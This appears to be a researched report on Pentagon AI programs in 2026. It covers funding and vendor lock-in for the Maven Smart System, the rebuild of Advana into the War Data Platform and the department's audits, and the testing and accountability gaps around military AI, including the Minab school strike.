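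DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Mission Command Applications pays for licenses on several networks, cloud computing, and engineers who connect new data sources to MSS. It also pays other companies to build applications for the platform. Another $60 million would go to a "virtual joint operations center", which would let troops with poor connections follow events through a web browser.

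The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on this program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. The request for fiscal 2027 is more than eight times the 2026 amount, and the Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Budget officials attributed the increase to the program's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record.

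The $2.3 billion also includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle management system meant to work alongside MSS. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the two together. The Joint Fires Network may account for most of the gap between the $2.3 billion and the figure for Mission Command Applications, but the published breakdowns do not confirm this.

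ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* describes the same sum as a five-year total. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the Pentagon plans to spend more than $9.6 billion over five years on Mission Command Applications alone.

It is hard to say what the extra money would buy. If the $240 million for 2026 supported 100,000 users, each cost about $2,400. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for more than 800,000 users, over a quarter of the department. The Pentagon may want that many users, or it may expect to spend much more on computing and engineering for each one. Other budgets may have covered part of the cost in 2026, which would make $2,400 too low. The budget documents link the expansion to a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative", but a Pentagon spokesperson declined to explain what that is.

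### What Congress has decided

Congress had made no final decision on this money by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the defense spending bill 34 to 27 on 24 June, as it announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate's version was still a committee draft on 15 November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026).

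The senators' draft would provide about $1.073 trillion, almost exactly what the president had requested for the activities it covers, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It excludes military construction, family housing and nuclear weapons programs, which other bills fund. The matching total does not mean the senators accepted every item. How much either bill would give Maven is unconfirmed. Congress had not finished the separate authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs, by 3 September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

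The delay matters because fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. When Congress is late, the Pentagon usually operates on stopgap funding at the previous year's level, which would be about $240 million for Mission Command Applications unless Congress made an exception. A stopgap delayed the CDAO's share of Maven in 2022, and the military operated under one for all of fiscal 2025.

The Marine Corps expanded its use of MSS on 1 October anyway. It told units at every level to give authorized staff their own accounts, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer her question about the contract's value.

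### The case for a single system

Cameron Stanley's argument for relying on MSS is that staff can now do in one system what used to take eight or nine. GAO had also criticized the commands and services for building their own data-sharing systems in isolation, and the Pentagon could recreate that problem if it paid a second company to build a rival platform.

Stanley also prefers renting software to owning it. "I'll pay a license for that, so you don't have to worry about development," he told a cybersecurity summit in September, according to Croxton. The supplier then has to maintain and improve the product, and the Pentagon benefits from work done for other customers. But a customer that rents usually loses the software when it stops paying, which gives the supplier a strong bargaining position when the license is up for renewal.

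Officials' descriptions of who owns MSS are hard to reconcile. The Marine Corps called it a "government-owned, contractor-operated" platform in its October message and said the Pentagon owned the data and interfaces. In March, Stanley had called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". CSIS found that the company's unpublished documents similarly describe MSS as "powered by the Palantir Platform".

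Most likely, the government owns the data and the connections to other systems, while Palantir owns the underlying software. If so, the Pentagon could take its data to another company but would have to rebuild many of the tools its staff use every day. Radha Plumb had wanted the government to own the links between pieces of data, but who owns them is unconfirmed.

### The risk of lock-in

The former senior defense official warned DefenseScoop that if Palantir made MSS the "platform of platforms" for command and control, it "would lock them in for a decade". The ten-year figure is a guess, but the Pentagon's budget plans already run to 2031. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the new status put MSS in "as permanent a position as a program can get".

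The Pentagon has some protection against dependence on Palantir. Shannon Clark, a Palantir executive, told reporters in 2024 that the company intended to connect MSS to any new data system or AI tool that the government bought and wanted to include. The Pentagon later replaced Claude in MSS within months, so it can change at least one important part. The 2027 request also includes money for other companies to build applications. This would give the Pentagon more choice, but if it left Palantir, someone would have to move or rebuild every application built for MSS.

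Drawing a lesson from the dispute with Anthropic, Michael said, "Never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," according to CSIS. He has not publicly applied the same rule to the platform the models run on. One reason to treat the platform differently is that staff can switch between chatbots but need to share one map. Still, Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was, because MSS holds the commands' working processes as well as a model.

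The Pentagon could keep one platform and reduce the risk of lock-in by testing whether it can switch to another. For example, it could ask another company to take the data and links for one command's logistics work and run the same tasks on that company's software. The cost of the trial would show how locked in the department is. It is unconfirmed whether the CDAO has tried anything like this.

### Awards without competition

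Moving MSS to the Army's agreement should make purchasing faster, because offices can place orders without negotiating a new contract, but they will not compare Palantir's offer with a competitor's each time. The Pentagon may get a discount for buying in bulk, but outsiders cannot check because no license price has been published.

Another memo from Feinberg has added to concern about Palantir's position. The 4 August memo, titled "Funding Palantir", concerned delays in producing and maintaining munitions. In it, he told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to continue the funding through 2028. Feinberg did not mention Maven, so the money should not be counted in the program's cost. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that Feinberg also did not specify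 the products or which budgets would pay for them.

Wakeman (2026) noted in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg had left out the justifications required for buying from a single source, though officials may have written them separately. A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos were "standard practice" and that the department issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to name any.

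Burger urged the public to look closely at the ties between technology executives and the Trump administration, and described Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, as "incredibly close to the vice president". Two of the CDAO's deputies had also worked for Palantir. None of this shows that favoritism decided the Maven awards. MSS was already spreading under the Biden administration, which signed the first production contract, and Probasco thinks it is growing "because people like it". Its popularity is a good reason to keep buying the system, but also makes it harder for the Pentagon to bargain over the price.

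## What is the War Data Platform, and why was Advana rebuilt?

The War Data Platform copies records from hundreds of Pentagon computer systems and puts them into common formats, so that staff, auditors and AI programs can use them together. It grew out of Advana, which the comptroller's office built to help the Pentagon pass a financial audit. Advana became so popular for other work that its technology could no longer handle the demand, and in January 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO to rebuild it. The Pentagon failed its audit again that November, although the platform's financial controls had passed an independent examination.

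### The audit problem

The Pentagon is the only major federal agency that has never received a clean audit opinion, according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025). Congress has given it until 31 December 2028 to get one. A clean, or "unmodified", opinion means the auditor thinks the financial statements are fair, and an adverse opinion means the auditor thinks they are not. A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion, for example because the agency's systems cannot supply enough evidence (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon received a disclaimer for fiscal 2025, when it had about $4.6 trillion in assets, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditor's Reports on the DoD FY 2025 Financial Statements*.

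The evidence is poor partly because it is scattered. One system may record an order, another the payment and a third the delivery. Before Advana, staff had to pull data from thousands of business systems that could not exchange it, according to DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. To test a total, an auditor needs a complete list of the transactions behind it, which the Pentagon calls the "universe of transactions". The Department of War's *Other Information* for fiscal 2025 still listed the universe of transactions as a material weakness, meaning one of the department's most serious accounting flaws.

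In December 2017 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a shared repository for its business data, and the comptroller's staff and private companies built Advana in response. Breaking Defense dates its start to 2019, while Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) gives 2021. The 2019 date fits better because the Pentagon already discussed Advana in its financial report for fiscal 2019.

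### From accounting tool to shared platform

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company, won a five-year contract in 2021 to expand Advana. DefenseScoop puts the contract's value at $647 million and Defense One at $674 million, so two digits are probably swapped in one of the figures. Advana soon had about 20,000 users in 42 organizations. By 2023, the year after it moved to the CDAO, it had more than 72,000 users.

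Leaders had pushed commands and offices hard to adopt Advana, but it also proved useful. In less than a year, it was helping US troops and their European partners track munitions and other supplies for Ukraine. In July 2022, the inspector general criticized parts of the military for adopting it too slowly. The Joint Staff came to use it to plan for large wars, and units used it in exercises to practice supplying troops under attack.

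By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The data came from 437 systems in at least 55 organizations. Only 50 of the systems were financial, and the rest served other purposes, such as logistics or unit readiness.

In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) put the number of data sources at more than 700. The platform had not necessarily grown, since one system can supply several sources. The current numbers of users and applications are unconfirmed.

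### How the platform matches a payment

Suppose an air base orders tires from Miller Tire. The base's purchasing system records the order, and a payment office elsewhere records the payment in a different system.

| | Purchasing system | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number | AB-1234-26-0017 | AB1234260017 |
| Supplier | Miller Tire | Miller Tire & Rubber LLC |
| Date | 28 September 2026 | 10/02/26 |
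| Amount | $12,400 | $12,152 |

An accountant would soon see that these records belong together, but a computer that looks for identical entries would report an unpaid order and a payment with no matching order. The government's fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the dates fall in different fiscal years and a mistake could distort the accounts for both.

The platform first has to ingest a copy of each record. Systems send their data through an interface such as a cloud service, a file transfer or an e-mail. For the audit, the Pentagon chose 70 critical systems that hold most of its financial data and set up recurring feeds from them. Databricks software takes in the data, according to *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026). At this stage, validation checks should catch a file with missing columns or a date in an invalid format.

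Next, the software cleans the data. It removes the hyphens from the contract number, puts both dates in the same format and links both of the supplier's names to one identification number. It should also keep the original entries so an auditor can see what it changed.

The Pentagon then uses Palantir's Foundry software to reconcile the transactions. The contract number and supplier now agree, but the payment is $248 too low, exactly 2 percent of the price. If the contract offers a 2 percent discount for prompt payment, the software can match the records and note the reason. Otherwise, it should send the case to an accountant. The rules need careful tuning, because loose ones will pair unrelated records and hide real errors, while strict ones will leave staff with a huge number of exceptions.

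Other users can check a catalog to see where the matched data came from, who is responsible for them and when they last changed. Access rules determine which data each user may see. For example, the base's finance staff might see only their own purchases, while an auditor could see everyone's. Finally, the platform supplies the data to dashboards, which might show how many payments still lack an order, and to AI models, which might look for duplicate invoices.

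A perfect match shows only that two records agree, so someone still has to confirm that the tires arrived and are in the warehouse. Inventory was another of the department's material weaknesses in fiscal 2025, and better software cannot correct that weakness without accurate counts of what the military owns.

### A victim of its own success

A Federal News Network article based on an interview with Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, called Advana a "victim of its own success." Mapes said the platform had acquired many tools that were useful to somebody but may not have served the whole department. Each tool needed maintenance, and together they made the platform harder to change.

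By June 2024 the strain was so great that the CDAO stopped developing new features and worked instead on improving the user interface and strengthening the underlying technology. Its leaders also decided to split Advana in two. One part would serve troops, who often needed classified data urgently, and the other would hold slower-moving business records. The two would stay connected so that commanders could use supply data in their plans.

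A month later, the office announced the Advancing AI Multiple Award Contract to pay for this, worth up to $15 billion over ten years. Several companies would have worked alongside Booz Allen. The office published a draft request for proposals that November, but in July 2025 the Pentagon canceled the draft and put the whole plan on hold without awarding any of the money.

The office had meanwhile lost many of the people who could have done the work. A defense official told Defense One that the Pentagon had cut contracted staff by 80 percent and that turnover was close to 60 percent. A person familiar with the matter disputed the cause, attributing the contractor cuts to normal changes between contracts. Commercial software could not easily replace the missing experts, because the Pentagon must check the security of everything it connects. One source said adding a single data source could take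 months.

The office kept postponing upgrades. Officials warned that commands were again keeping data to themselves, and some said staff in a few places had gone back to requesting data by phone and e-mail. The Pentagon replied that "claims of dysfunction are unfounded". But in January 2026 a senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop that Advana had received an adverse opinion in its fiscal 2025 controls examination, which supports the critics on at least one point.

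The department also left Advana out of its fiscal 2025 financial report, after discussing it every year since fiscal 2019. The official said a new accounting standard called for a more concise report. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight suspected the omission reflected a change in how leaders saw the platform. Both explanations are possible, but the omission also spared the Pentagon from having to describe Advana's progress in the year it failed the examination.

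### The memo of January 2026

In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), Feinberg praised Advana as a "cornerstone" but said that six years of growth had made it too complex. He divided it into three programs. The Pentagon released the memo with Hegseth's memos on AI strategy and innovation, and MeriTalk attributed it to Hegseth, but it is on the deputy secretary's letterhead and DefenseScoop names Feinberg as its author.

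| Program | Job | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| War Data Platform | Expand the core data layer and give applications and AI agents a standard way to use it | CDAO |
| Advana for Financial Management | Run the old finance applications and support the audit | A manager chosen by the comptroller, with staff from the CDAO |
| War Data Platform Application Services | Close or move all the other applications and help organizations connect new ones | CDAO |

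The finance program returned only partly to the comptroller, although news reports described it as going back. Feinberg wanted the comptroller to have as much independence on the platform as a military service, but he also made the CDAO's leaders responsible for overseeing all three programs. The comptroller therefore sets the audit's priorities but still depends on the CDAO for the technology.

The idea of separating business work from military work dated from 2024, and Feinberg mainly added deadlines. By 8 February the CDAO had to move more staff to the finance program, and the comptroller had to name the program's manager. By 10 March the CDAO had to give Feinberg a plan for the new platform and a review of every application, aimed at dropping those that served no critical purpose. It had until 9 May to write formal requirements. Feinberg also asked for a progress report every 45 days.

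The CDAO has until 270 days after the platform is fully operational to recommend whether the new programs should become programs of record, but Feinberg did not set a date for full operation. The office could therefore take years to finish and still meet the deadline. But Stanley said in June that the platform would become a program of record "pretty soon".

### What the platform should give AI agents

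An AI agent that plans a brigade's resupply, for example, needs data on warehouse stock, available aircraft and the number of soldiers in the brigade. Without a shared platform, its developers must get permission from the owner of each system that holds this data and write a separate connection to each one. If one system counts ammunition in rounds and another in crates, the developers must also notice the difference and convert the units.

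The War Data Platform is supposed to do this work once for everybody. Feinberg asked for standard data access and "self-service" connections, so that an organization could attach a new agent without a long project. The platform would supply the facts, and a language model such as Gemini would interpret them. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that without well-labeled data the Pentagon has to rely on badly organized local collections and on a model's general training, which includes little about war.

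Stanley said the platform had already shown its value in the war with Iran, where his office added "dozens of new feeds in real time" at the command's request. In his written testimony, he named two of the data sets, GATES and TRAC2ES, which cover logistics and personnel, and said that data now flowed in both directions. The platform also runs in a shared digital workspace that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to organize aid and training for Ukraine.

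These examples suggest that the office can connect systems quickly when a command urgently needs them. They do not show how accurate the new data were or whether commanders made better decisions. The speed may come from better technology, but it could also come from skipping some checks, as the inspector general found the office had done on earlier connections.

### Who runs it, who builds it and what it costs

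Liz Chirico is the program director, according to the CDAO. The main contractor is Accenture Federal Services, a subsidiary of the consulting company Accenture. The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, gave Accenture Federal Services a task order on the CDAO's behalf on 25 June 2026. The company beat four other bidders, according to *Accenture Federal Services Wins $821M CDAO Task Order for War Data Platform* (Edwards, 2026).

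The order lasts one year, and the government can extend it four times. If it uses all four extensions, Accenture could receive up to $821.3 million, or about $164 million a year. Booz Allen's contract averaged at most about $135 million a year, based on the higher of its two reported values. Booz Allen was due to keep supporting Advana until early 2027, so the two contracts overlap. The platform's total cost is unconfirmed because the published figures do not show what the Pentagon pays separately for Databricks, Palantir and cloud computing.

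A former senior defense official criticized the award, telling DefenseScoop, "You don't fix a broken program by changing the name on the cover sheet." The official objected that the Pentagon had again hired a traditional consulting company, under a contract that pays for costs instead of results, when the administration was telling agencies to do the opposite. At least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture's subsidiary.

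The Pentagon answered that the competition was fair and that the order would combine different kinds of pricing in the first year before moving to fixed prices. Combining them is reasonable if nobody yet knows how much work the old applications will need, since a company asked for a fixed price would either charge extra for the risk or do as little as possible. But it protects taxpayers only if the Pentagon later switches to fixed prices.

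The Pentagon also said that the initial work should produce measurable results within six months, which would be 25 December 2026 if counted from the award. It has not said publicly what it will measure, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether Accenture succeeded.

The CDAO also moved the GAMECHANGER policy search tool to GenAI.mil in June, and the 70 financial feeds were running by November. In August, officials still described better links between networks and wider use on classified networks as future work. It is unconfirmed whether the CDAO has finished reviewing the old applications, or when it expects full operation.

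### Has it helped the audit?

In 2026 the Department of War announced the best result so far, a clean opinion on the platform's financial controls. Independent examiners assessed whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. Auditors across the department can rely on this kind of examination instead of each testing the platform again.

The opinion is a clear improvement on the adverse one for fiscal 2025. Accenture deserves little credit, since it won its order five days before the period ended. The Pentagon credited the CDAO, the comptroller's office and the Navy, which Feinberg had invited to lend technical staff.

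The department as a whole still failed its ninth audit, whose results it released on 16 November 2026, and it has never passed one, according to Stone's *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (2026). Jules Hurst, the comptroller, emphasized that for the first time most of the Pentagon's assets, about 56 percent, would have clean opinions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) described this as 14 of 25 reporting units passing.

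The 56 percent includes several audit opinions that the Pentagon does not expect until January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). The count of 14 units probably includes them too.

The platform matters more to Hurst's plan for the next two years. Auditors usually prefer to test whether an organization's systems and procedures are reliable, because they can then check fewer individual transactions. Hurst told Vincent that the Pentagon could not repair all its systems in time. It will instead copy their data into the War Data Platform and focus on proving that the data are correct. Fixing material weaknesses will no longer be a main measure of progress.

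This could work, because an organization with weak systems can still have correct accounts. For the same reason, a clean opinion in 2028 might be little evidence that the old systems had improved, and the Pentagon would have to keep checking their output every year.

Hurst is also combining 25 sets of financial statements into eight, and an accounting firm is taking over the department-wide audit from the inspector general. Because of these changes, it will be hard to tell how much the platform contributed if the results improve. The first test is the working capital fund, through which parts of the department sell goods and services to one another. Hurst expects a clean opinion on its accounts for fiscal 2027, a year before one for the whole department.

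### Who can see the data, and are they right?

Hegseth's AI strategy and Feinberg's memo both depend on the platform's nonfinancial data, such as records of munitions and unit readiness. The controls on these data were much weaker when the DoW Office of Inspector General examined them. Its audit, published in May 2026, covered only the 387 nonfinancial systems.

The office had no data-sharing agreement for 78 of those systems. Such an agreement sets out each side's duties and any limits on how the data may be used. One of the three systems that the auditors studied closely had been connected for almost three years before it got one. The office routinely checked incoming financial data for errors, but it generally left the checking of other data to the systems' owners and users. When a transfer failed, the office did not automatically tell the system's owner.

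Control over user access was also loose. The auditors asked for the access forms of 29 users who could change how data moved into the platform, and found that 26 of the forms did not properly justify that access. Fourteen forms were for contractors whose permission had expired, in one case in May 2019. Ordinary users lost their accounts after 180 days without logging in, but someone who changed jobs could keep access by logging in from time to time.

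The auditors did not report any misuse of the data, and some of the contractors may still have needed their access. The evidence on access dates from April 2025, before the restructuring and during the staff losses. Officials partly blamed those losses, but they also said they had not thought the federal security standards applied to every source system, and more staff would not have changed that belief.

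Research and Engineering, replying for the CDAO, satisfied the auditors on only two of their 12 recommendations. It refused to write agreements for the 78 systems and said it would require them in the future only where data had unusual sharing rules, which would make new connections faster. The auditors objected that the platform holds many kinds of data, including health records, and that the standards require a written agreement for every connection. Whether they have since settled the dispute is unconfirmed.

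Pooling the data makes these gaps more serious. Records of a soldier's pay, medical evacuation and travel might once have been in three systems, each with an owner who could refuse a request. On a shared platform, a user with broad access could combine them, and an AI agent could do so for thousands of soldiers in minutes. It is also harder for system owners to refuse now that they must justify any refusal to Emil Michael within seven days. Feinberg asked for "secure" development in his memo but gave nobody a task concerning privacy. It is unconfirmed whether an agent can see only what its user is allowed to see.

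The auditors recommended a banner to warn users wherever the office had not applied the controls and the data might be wrong. A banner would help a person reading a dashboard, but an AI agent would need the warning attached to the data, or it could report a doubtful munitions count to a commander as fact.

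## Who tests these systems, and who answers when they fail?

The Pentagon largely tests its own AI, and since August 2025 one under secretary, Emil Michael, has supervised both the CDAO and much of the testing. The department's main rule on human control covers weapons but probably not software that only recommends targets. These gaps drew public attention after 28 February 2026, when US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and the role of the Maven Smart System (MSS) was still in dispute.

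### The ethical principles of 2020

On 21 February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI. Kathleen Hicks repeated them in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the department's directive on weapons that can select or attack targets with little human input. The table's last column gives an example of what each principle could mean for a target in MSS.

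| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | An officer answers for approving the strike |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether a model mislabels the vehicles of one region more often |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | An analyst can see which record labeled a building, and how old it is |
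| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for them throughout its life | Developers test a model again before a unit uses it over new terrain |
| Governable | Staff can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | Operators turn off an algorithm whose accuracy has fallen |

The principles cover office software as well as weapons, but they set no maximum error rate or minimum amount of testing. The "reliable" principle is the hardest to reconcile with the office's large programs, because GenAI.mil is a general tool with no fixed list of uses and MSS has spread from targeting to logistics and budgets. A test of how well MSS finds vehicles would reveal little about whether it counts missiles correctly.

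### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not define "appropriate".

CNAS (2023) noted that Hicks kept this phrase unchanged from the 2012 version and that it had been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the revision as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity. Some flexibility is practical because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles and cannot approve every interception, while planners who want to bomb a building may have months.

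According to DefenseScoop (2023), the directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon should attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Some homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

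Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt from this review. All of them must still pass realistic tests, and their operators must have clear controls and data sources they can audit.

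MSS is probably outside these rules. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and MSS by itself fires nothing. If the software sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, an arrangement that Palantir's representatives have described, it might count as part of a weapon. The combination would probably be semi-autonomous, because a person would have approved the target. In that case the testing rules would apply, but the senior review would not. How the Pentagon's lawyers classify MSS is unconfirmed.

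This boundary made more sense when the main worry was a machine that fired by itself. A recommendation can shape a strike just as much. An officer who approves every target on a list has exercised judgment in the directive's sense, even without knowing how old the records behind the list are.

### The duty to check a target

The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools an attacker uses. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, and they must take feasible precautions to verify targets and limit harm to civilians. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

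How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. Troops under fire can check very little, but the military can compare a fixed building that has been on a target list for years with recent pictures at almost any time. Wes Bryant, the senior adviser on targeting at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the first imagery and intelligence on a target are "just the start", and that nobody should strike solely because an agency has supplied an image. He also said that relying on outdated imagery was common.

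A commander cannot delegate this duty to software. But the decision is judged legally on the information the commander had or could reasonably have obtained, so it matters whether the screen shows the date of a record or just a colored outline.

### The office's own safeguards

Hicks approved a responsible AI strategy in June 2022 to put the five principles into practice. In a 2023 directive, she told the chief digital and AI officer to work with Research and Engineering on "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. The officer also had to monitor AI in weapons, issue guidance on testing it and advise the secretary about it.

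The responsible AI toolkit, which the office released in November 2023, was the most practical result. It gives project teams a series of questions, such as who could be harmed if the system fails and who will monitor it after release, and points them to tools for testing and documentation. The office made it voluntary, so a team under pressure could skip it without breaking a rule.

The office's best-known red-teaming trial, in which people tried to make AI systems fail, concerned military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts test three language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to results the office announced in January 2025.

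That total is hard to interpret without the severity of each problem or the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The design was sound, though, because people who knew the work tested the models on specific tasks. Analysts could test the language models in MSS the same way, using old target files for which they already know the correct answers. It is unconfirmed whether the office has tried this, how many testers it kept after the departures of 2025, or whether teams still use the toolkit.

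### How Hegseth redefined "responsible AI"

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 has a section on "responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wanted models with no ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers and no supplier limits on lawful military use. He gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. Whether the office met that deadline is unconfirmed.

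Hegseth left the five principles formally in place without mentioning them. But he told the office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo, so their future was uncertain. A benchmark for objectivity could serve the principles' aims of reducing bias and improving reliability, but the new definition does not cover tracing where an answer came from or switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

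The Department of War memo lists the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to remove as data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Defense One (2026) also counted responsible AI and ethics among them. Hegseth did not name ethics rules, though they could fall under "other policies".

The greater risk to the safeguards is the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive rules not set by statute. The board could waive the principles and the directive's requirement for realistic testing, but not the law of armed conflict. It is unconfirmed whether the board has waived any test.

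### Who checks from outside the office?

The director of operational test and evaluation runs the Pentagon's most independent testing office, which checks whether major systems work under realistic conditions. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the director sets standards for those tests and for monitoring the weapons after they enter service.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplicated work. The services run many tests of their own, so some of the work may have been redundant. But AI creates more testing work, because a new version of a model can behave differently from the last, and Hegseth now wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

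It is also unclear whether MSS gets this scrutiny, because the director approves test plans only for the largest programs and others the office has chosen to oversee. DefenseScoop reported that Steve Feinberg promised rigorous testing when he ordered MSS to become a program of record, but it is unconfirmed whether MSS has since had an independent operational test.

Michael's staff oversee the earlier, developmental tests. He also supervises the Test Resource Management Center, which Breaking Defense listed under him after the January reorganization. An official in his position can make sure that developers hear about faults quickly. But he has promised speed, and he would have to delay his own projects if the results were bad.

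Auditors have found weaknesses in the Pentagon's management more often than in the AI itself. In June 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and the Pentagon agreed to write some. The later audits of CJADC2, the Defense Digital Service and the War Data Platform also dealt mainly with planning, record-keeping and access to data, and none of these audits measured how often an AI model was wrong.

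In the defense act for fiscal 2024, Congress required the Pentagon to report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 required regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Both requirements are limited to what the directive covers, so if MSS is not a weapon, the Pentagon can comply with them without telling Congress anything about MSS, even though it helped choose targets in Iran.

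### The strike on the school at Minab

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes on the first morning of the war. Early reports put the death toll above 170, but the local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, although most accounts describe it as a girls' school.

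The school building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reported that satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show a wall going up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. According to Crust News, the preliminary American finding, which leaked in March, was that Central Command had taken the building's coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed it as part of the compound.

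According to The New York Times (2026), the entry was old partly because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

The military had several chances to catch the mistake. Years earlier, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note. Investigators found that the note was missed and that the relevant systems did not communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

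Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have shown the walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

### What part did AI play?

Investigators considered early on whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, but Semafor's sources blamed people. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with MSS to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, interpreted that reporting to mean that this particular strike had not necessarily involved the Claude-powered tools.

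According to Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

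These accounts may be compatible. Suppose the old database entry passed into MSS, the software recommended the site along with hundreds of others, and an officer approved it without looking at recent pictures. One official could fairly call that human error, and another could call it overreliance on AI.

But "recommended" could describe very different things. A language model might have picked out the site from intelligence reports, in which case the AI would have helped to choose the school. Or the software might only have copied an existing target onto the board and matched it with a missile, passing on a choice that people had made years before, perhaps in a tidy display that discouraged questions. The public record does not settle which happened, what the reviewers saw, how long they had or whether the screen showed how old the target record was.

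Lawfare argued that the presence of AI was irrelevant because the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed. The old database entry supports that view, since it would have endangered the school even in a war without AI. Supporters of MSS can point to the missed note as an argument for the platform, which is meant to connect separate systems. But MSS could have helped here only if someone had connected the analyst's tool to it and a reviewer had then read the note.

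### Who has answered for it?

Nobody has done so publicly. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made". OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station. An official attributed the delay after that to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and there were several layers of possible mistakes.

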